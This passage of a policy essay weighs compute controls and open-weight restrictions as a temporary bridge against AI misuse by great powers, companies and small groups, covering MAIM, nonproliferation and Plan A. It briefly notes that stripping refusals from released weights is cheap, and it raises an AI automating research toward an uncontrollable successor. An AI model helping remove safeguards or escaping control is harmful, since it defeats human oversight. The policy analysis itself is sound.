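Great powers also need a way to talk during a crisis. Kyle Chan suggests in the Brookings collection that a terrorist group might attack one country and make the attack look as if it came from another. An emergency line between Washington and Beijing would let each side check with the other before retaliating. It would cost very little and could be ready long before a treaty.

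### A plan that already divides the actors

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published Superintelligence Strategy. They proposed using the threat of sabotage to restrain states, and nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors.

The threat of sabotage is known as mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Its proponents argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI capable of overwhelming it. It would attack the project first, perhaps by hacking a training run and, if that failed, by damaging the data centre. The threat is believable because frontier data centres are large, hot and difficult to hide. If every state expects such an attack, none should dare to race ahead. MAIM is also a bridge strategy, since Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best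 Option*, hope that it will hold for some years, until states can agree on something that each can verify.

The main criticism is that nobody knows when to attack. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no trigger as clear as a nuclear attack is for nuclear deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that governments will find it harder to observe a rival's progress than the plan assumes. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis examines the conditions a working deterrent would have to meet. He worries that AI could go from automating its own research to superintelligence in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond.

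Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the plan does name a trigger, fully automated AI research, and that most projections give rivals months or years to react. They add that a vague threat can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested that threat. Smaller acts of sabotage could make the limits clearer as a crisis developed.

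That reply is fair about red lines but less convincing about observation. Everyone can see a blackout, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are used to serve customers or to automate research. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on spies at first and on verification later. If verification isn't ready, a government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also object that a state would lose about as much by stopping its AI project as it would from sabotage, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that racing would still leave the state worse off, because it would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions to everyone else. Their answer seems right for a cautious government, but less so for one that expects to win.

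Delaney, who wrote the criticism with Wildeford, estimates how likely MAIM is to work if the United States leads and China has to decide whether to attack. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The combined chance of success is about 25%. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that a government shouldn't rely on MAIM as its main defence.

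The nonproliferation half of the plan would track advanced chips, protect weights, and add safeguards that stop models from helping attackers. Toner's main objection is that the cost of any fixed capability keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned enough soil to extract the uranium from. An indefinite ban on dangerous AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

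Toner reports that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two to prepare, which they think would matter a great deal because they expect AI to advance so quickly. Toner largely agrees with that version, but thinks Hendrycks and his co-authors mean an indefinite ban. On the evidence from open-weight models, a ban of that kind looks hopeless, though a short delay would be worthwhile. Adding one month to a buffer of four to seven months would lengthen it by 14–25%.

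Toner also admits that adaptation could fail. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving defenders almost no time to adapt. Several new threats could also arrive at once. In such cases, even a modest delay from compute controls might justify the controls' drawbacks.

The two halves of the plan also conflict. Nonproliferation requires companies to secure their weights, but MAIM works only while rivals can see into each other's projects and damage them. Delaney lists avoiding the very highest level of cybersecurity as a policy for people who favour MAIM. A laboratory could perhaps keep out criminals while remaining vulnerable to foreign intelligence agencies, but if an agency stole the weights and leaked them, small groups would still get the model. The RAND proposal to make AI companies resilient would weaken the threat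 of sabotage that MAIM needs.

### What to start on now

A defence has to start early if its deadline is close or if it takes a long time to build. Fast patching and secured weights are urgent because their deadlines are close. Outbreak detection and stockpiles may have later deadlines, but they take longer to build because governments have to fund, buy and maintain physical equipment. Verification may take longest because rivals have to agree to it, so the research should start well before anyone is ready to negotiate. The table gives one measure of readiness for each class, which doesn't cover all the defences that class calls for.

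| Class | What closes the window | Defence needed first | Present readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great powers | Enough home-made, smuggled, rented or hidden chips | Hardened infrastructure, with verification ready before any agreement | Public data match 15% of frontier AI chips to particular data centres (Epoch AI, 2026) |
| Companies | Cheaper training, outdated thresholds or weaker laws | Secured weights, then independent tests before release | xAI published Grok 4's safety documents more than a month late in 2025 (Withers) |
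| Small groups | A published, leaked or stolen model | Fast patching against cyberattacks; DNA screening and outbreak detection against biological ones | Most of the 13 "unforgivable" software flaws named in 2007 were still widespread in 2025 (Withers) |

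## Must a bridge strategy be judged separately for each class of actor?

A bridge strategy works only if the defence needed against each class of actor is ready before compute controls stop working against that class. This condition is easy to overlook when people ask how much time the controls provide on average. A society that had prepared for great powers and companies but not for terrorists would still be vulnerable to terrorists.

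The dates in this table are invented, to show how the arithmetic works.

| Class | Window closes | Defence ready | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great powers | 2034 | 2032 | 2 years |
| Companies | 2031 | 2029 | 2 years |
| Small groups | 2028 | 2029 | −1 year |
| Average | 2031 | 2030 | 1 year |

Small groups would have the capability for a year before anyone could defend against them. An official who looked only at the bottom row would miss this, because the average margin is a year to spare. If the government moved staff and money so that the defence against small groups arrived a year earlier and the other two defences a year later, the average margin would shrink to eight months, but the plan would meet the condition for every class.

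Uncertainty makes the condition harder to meet. If each of the three defences has an independent 80% chance of being ready in time, the chance that all three are ready is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If the chances aren't independent, it could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

Real defences take effect gradually. A hospital that has fixed most of its software flaws is safer than one that has fixed half, and a two-month delay matters much less for ransomware than for an engineered virus. The condition also applies to each capability separately, so a government could meet it for hacking but not for biology.

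### How the dates depend on each other

The three classes are not independent, mainly because anyone can copy a finished model. A small group's window closes at the earlier of two dates: when the group can train the model itself, or when somebody who can already train it publishes or loses the weights. If developer 1 trains the model at time T1 and its weights get out after a further delay L1, and so on for the other developers, the small group's date is

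the earliest of: T(small group), T1 + L1, T2 + L2, …

A developer that never lets its weights out has an infinite delay and drops out of the calculation.

In another invented example, a leading company trains a model with a dangerous skill in January 2028 and guards it well. A rival trains an equally good one in June and publishes it. If cost were the only barrier, a firm with $100 million would have trained such a model in 2029 and a small group in 2032. Because the rival published its model, both get one in June 2028, as soon as anyone else outside the two companies.

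A control that delayed the rival by a year would also have delayed the small group, to June 2029, whereas keeping the small group from buying training chips would have changed nothing. Real models follow a similar pattern, since small groups have recently waited four to seven months for an open-weight equivalent but would need years to train one.

The number of developers matters too. If each one had a 10% chance a year of publishing or losing its weights (again an invented figure), the chance that at least one did so within a year would be 19% with two developers, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. So when falling costs let more companies train a dangerous model, the small-group window is likely to close soon afterwards, even if small groups still cannot afford to train one.

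State-backed companies link small groups to great powers in the same way, because a change in American chip exports or in Beijing's policy on publication can affect when compute controls stop working against a criminal gang in a third country.

A government might also arm a group on purpose, as governments have long done with conventional weapons. It could hand over a model's weights or give the group an account on a server the government controls. The account looks safer for the sponsor, because it can close an account but can't take back a copy of the weights. Either way, the group gets the capability as soon as its sponsor chooses. If investigators can trace an attack to the sponsor, though, the threat of retaliation is a stronger deterrent than it is against terrorists acting alone.

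Great powers could also agree to keep models away from such groups, which could lengthen the small-group window. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that after the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol for this purpose. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which is far short of a working protocol.

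An agreement between states also depends on what small groups can do. *Introducing Plan A* warns that once a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, two states can no longer rely on an agreement that requires no trust, because either could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Unless great powers come to trust each other, an agreement between them therefore can't last beyond the point when small groups could train such an AI themselves.

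Some limits still differ between classes of actor. Publishing a model gives everyone the weights but no extra chips, so a state with a million chips can run far more copies than a gang with sixteen. After GLM-5.3 came out, China was still short of chips for mass deployment, and American companies still had their legal duties.

Some defences also work against more than one class of actor. Outbreak detection, for example, must be ready by the earliest date on which any class could release a virus. This helps a government with limited money, because a defence built for the first deadline may already be in place for the later ones. But if a shared defence fails, it may fail against every class.

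Separate judgement can therefore mean checking, for each class of actor and each capability, whether the control still works and whether the defence is in place. But separate ministries can't each manage a timetable for one class, because a decision to sell China more chips, or to let twenty companies train a model instead of two, changes several dates at once and requires recalculating them all.

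### Barnett's single window

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to, and doesn't divide the question by actor. He describes 15 developments that could take this option away. He rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new and more efficient kinds of AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can operate autonomously. Six more would be difficult to reverse, and only four are reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and a state's refusal to accept inspections.

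He also maps which developments can cause others. Eight of the other 14 can lead directly to somebody training a catastrophically dangerous model. In one chain, states refuse international inspection, which causes limits on research to fail, so algorithms keep improving until somebody trains a dangerous model and its weights get out. Even if a later government accepted inspection, nobody could undo the release of the weights.

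Barnett doesn't expect a clear warning along the way. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to test whether a model could set off catastrophically dangerous AI development by itself. He therefore recommends acting early. Governments could track existing chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, and steer small buyers towards renting chips in large data centres, all without halting AI development now.

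Barnett's account and the class-by-class account predict different outcomes after a dangerous release. On Barnett's account, a single release could make restraint close to impossible for everyone, because governments would have to control every cluster able to run the model. On the class-by-class account, compute controls would no longer work against small groups, but chip controls could still limit how widely a rival state used the model. The GLM-5.3 case so far fits the class-by-class account. It isn't a fair test of Barnett's, because he is mainly concerned with models that could cause a catastrophe or substantially help to build such a model.

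The best reply to Barnett is that the spread of a model can be irreversible even when the harm is not. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* says that thousands of open-weight variants without safeguards already circulate. But a repaired software flaw stays repaired, and a stockpiled mask works however many people have the model. Researchers can also see part of the window by measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

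That reply works for dangers that people can defend against, but not for a model that could automate the research leading to an uncontrollable successor, since no amount of patching or screening would obviously help. For such a model, Barnett seems right that there is effectively one window, which closes as soon as any actor who would misuse the model or run it carelessly obtains it.

### Should resilience come first?

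The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely much less on compute controls. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a powerful but ordinary technology, and that governments should prepare for its misuse rather than try to limit who has it. They returned to the subject in a 2026 essay for the institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson.

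They mainly compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation required a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, but it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They see no equivalent for AI, since the main techniques are public and capable adversaries can match the frontier within months. They conclude that if controls can delay adversaries by only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for when the capabilities become widely available.

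Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that relying on controls can leave a society worse prepared. They call nonproliferation brittle because a single leak can defeat it, and because it draws attention away from defences at the point of attack. They say it also concentrates the market, so that many services depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses. Computer worms in the 2000s exploited a similar dependence on Microsoft Windows. In the later essay, they add that one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat the controls, and that the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared for it.

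Their historical example is software that automatically searches other programs for flaws. For years, such tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, helped by their deeper access to the systems they were testing, and software became safer. The two researchers admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

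If they are right, compute controls should make little difference to the harm from small groups, and countries that spend more on defence should suffer less harm, whatever their chip policy. The evidence on open-weight models supports much of this. The bridge strategy also depends on people building the same defences, so the disagreement is about whether the extra months justify the drawbacks of the controls.

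The comparison with uranium is weaker for great powers, because the chip shortage limits how much AI China can run. The 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, so its case against nonproliferation doesn't cover one of the main reasons for controlling a rival state's chips. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the American chip controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree.

Governments also may not put resilience first if they drop the controls. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has done little on it so far. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. That is a fair explanation of why governments choose controls, but it also means that dropping them wouldn't produce the defences. A hospital that won't fix its software for another year still benefits from the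 extra months before its attackers get a better model.

The two researchers accept some of this. They think that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. They favour open models and wide access for resilience, but concede that both could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops that way.

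### Can a deal between states take care of small groups?

Plan A would rely on a deal between great powers to hold back everyone else by banning the training of new open-weight models from 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan would not involve searching for copies of older models or requiring a licence to own a computer. The ban would delay somebody publishing the weights.

Companies would still have to publish their research. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* explains why the plan would open the research but not the weights. Removing the refusals from a finished model takes far less compute than training a new model from published code, so weights are more useful to a terrorist or a covert project. It adds that outsiders can audit training code and data more easily than weights, which are a huge file of numbers. One reader disagreed, because many existing methods for examining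 a model need only its weights. An author conceded that the claim was somewhat misleading, since most of the training data would remain in a database that people couldn't fully audit.

If the ban held, a group with 16 H100s would have to train a model itself. For a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start of the ban, the group would wait roughly three to five years longer than the recent lag for open-weight models. This extra delay would be longer if regulators also slowed algorithmic progress, and would disappear if anyone leaked the weights. Publishing all research would partly undermine the ban, since it would give small groups the best methods as soon as their hardware was good enough.

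The ban would also come late for some dangers. By 2030, anyone will have been able to download GLM-5.3 for more than three years, and any better open models released in the meantime will be available too. The two governments also don't seem close to agreeing. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) describes support for open-weight models as common ground between Washington and Beijing. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House's AI framework of August 2026 left out open models.

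More seriously, one agreement would now hold back both the great powers and the small groups, so if it collapsed, the inspections and the ban on open weights could end together. The history of arms control is mixed on how likely that is. Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. *Introducing Plan A* notes that START and New START lasted for decades before the arrangement broke down in the 2020s, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A follow-up, *Additional research for Plan A*, mentions Tom Davidson's objection that the plan would add "dry tinder", meaning compute that companies built up under the agreement and could quickly turn to dangerous research if it failed. It also suggests a version of the plan that limits compute more and algorithms less.

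One of the plan's authors told a critic in the discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that Plan A "would still work OK" without the ban. Another reader expected terrorists to engineer pandemics in that case. The author replied that they probably would, eventually, but that the biological defences the plan describes for the early 2030s might prevent the worst. Without the ban, Plan A would therefore depend on the same readiness condition as any other bridge, because the defences would have to be in place before terrorists could use the models.

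### What a longer small-group window would cost

Rules that hold back great powers and companies fall mainly on chip factories, data centres and large developers. An Astral Codex Ten essay compares Plan A's chip rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which are a nuisance to doctors and patients but haven't created a police state. Holding back small groups is more intrusive, because it means restricting which models anyone may download. The essay calls the ban on open weights a real loss of freedom. It also raises the concern that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban without the duty to publish research, which is meant to keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

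The sharpest objection concerns privacy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that without new open-weight models, people could use advanced AI only on computers that governments can monitor. Plan A does include some zero-data-retention services, which don't store what users type. But the paper interprets the plan as capping these services at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, with up to 100 million under a weaker guarantee and 100 billion under none, so only about a millionth of the computing power would offer full privacy.

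A reader replied that few people run models at home, and that companies in several countries could compete to offer privacy. The critic answered that small businesses also run open models on their own servers, and that private tools protect even people who don't use them. If only criminals used encryption, for example, using it would be grounds for suspicion. The critic's argument is stronger, because a company that promises not to look at users' data could still do so.

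Restricting open-weight models would also bring practical losses, and some of the people who would lose access are building defences. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) posted in August argues that open weights make advanced AI more widely available and let organisations adapt it and run it on their own infrastructure. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that the provider of a closed model will build only a limited number of specialised tools around it, whereas anybody can build them around an open one. Researchers in any country can also inspect an open-weight model without trusting its developer, as The Wire China notes.

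The burden would also grow over time, as restrictions spread to ordinary hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A considers tradable limits on consumer computers, or a redesign of their chips so that they can't train AI, if production heads towards twice its present level. At current growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this kind of escalation and want supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. They recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

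A permanent ban would have these drawbacks for every model, including those with no unusual dangers. It seems better to delay releasing weights only for models with a specific dangerous skill, and only while defenders are using the time. Six extra months would roughly double the recent lag in hacking ability. A delay that long would need support from both Washington and Beijing, because a single developer that published early would end the delay for everyone.
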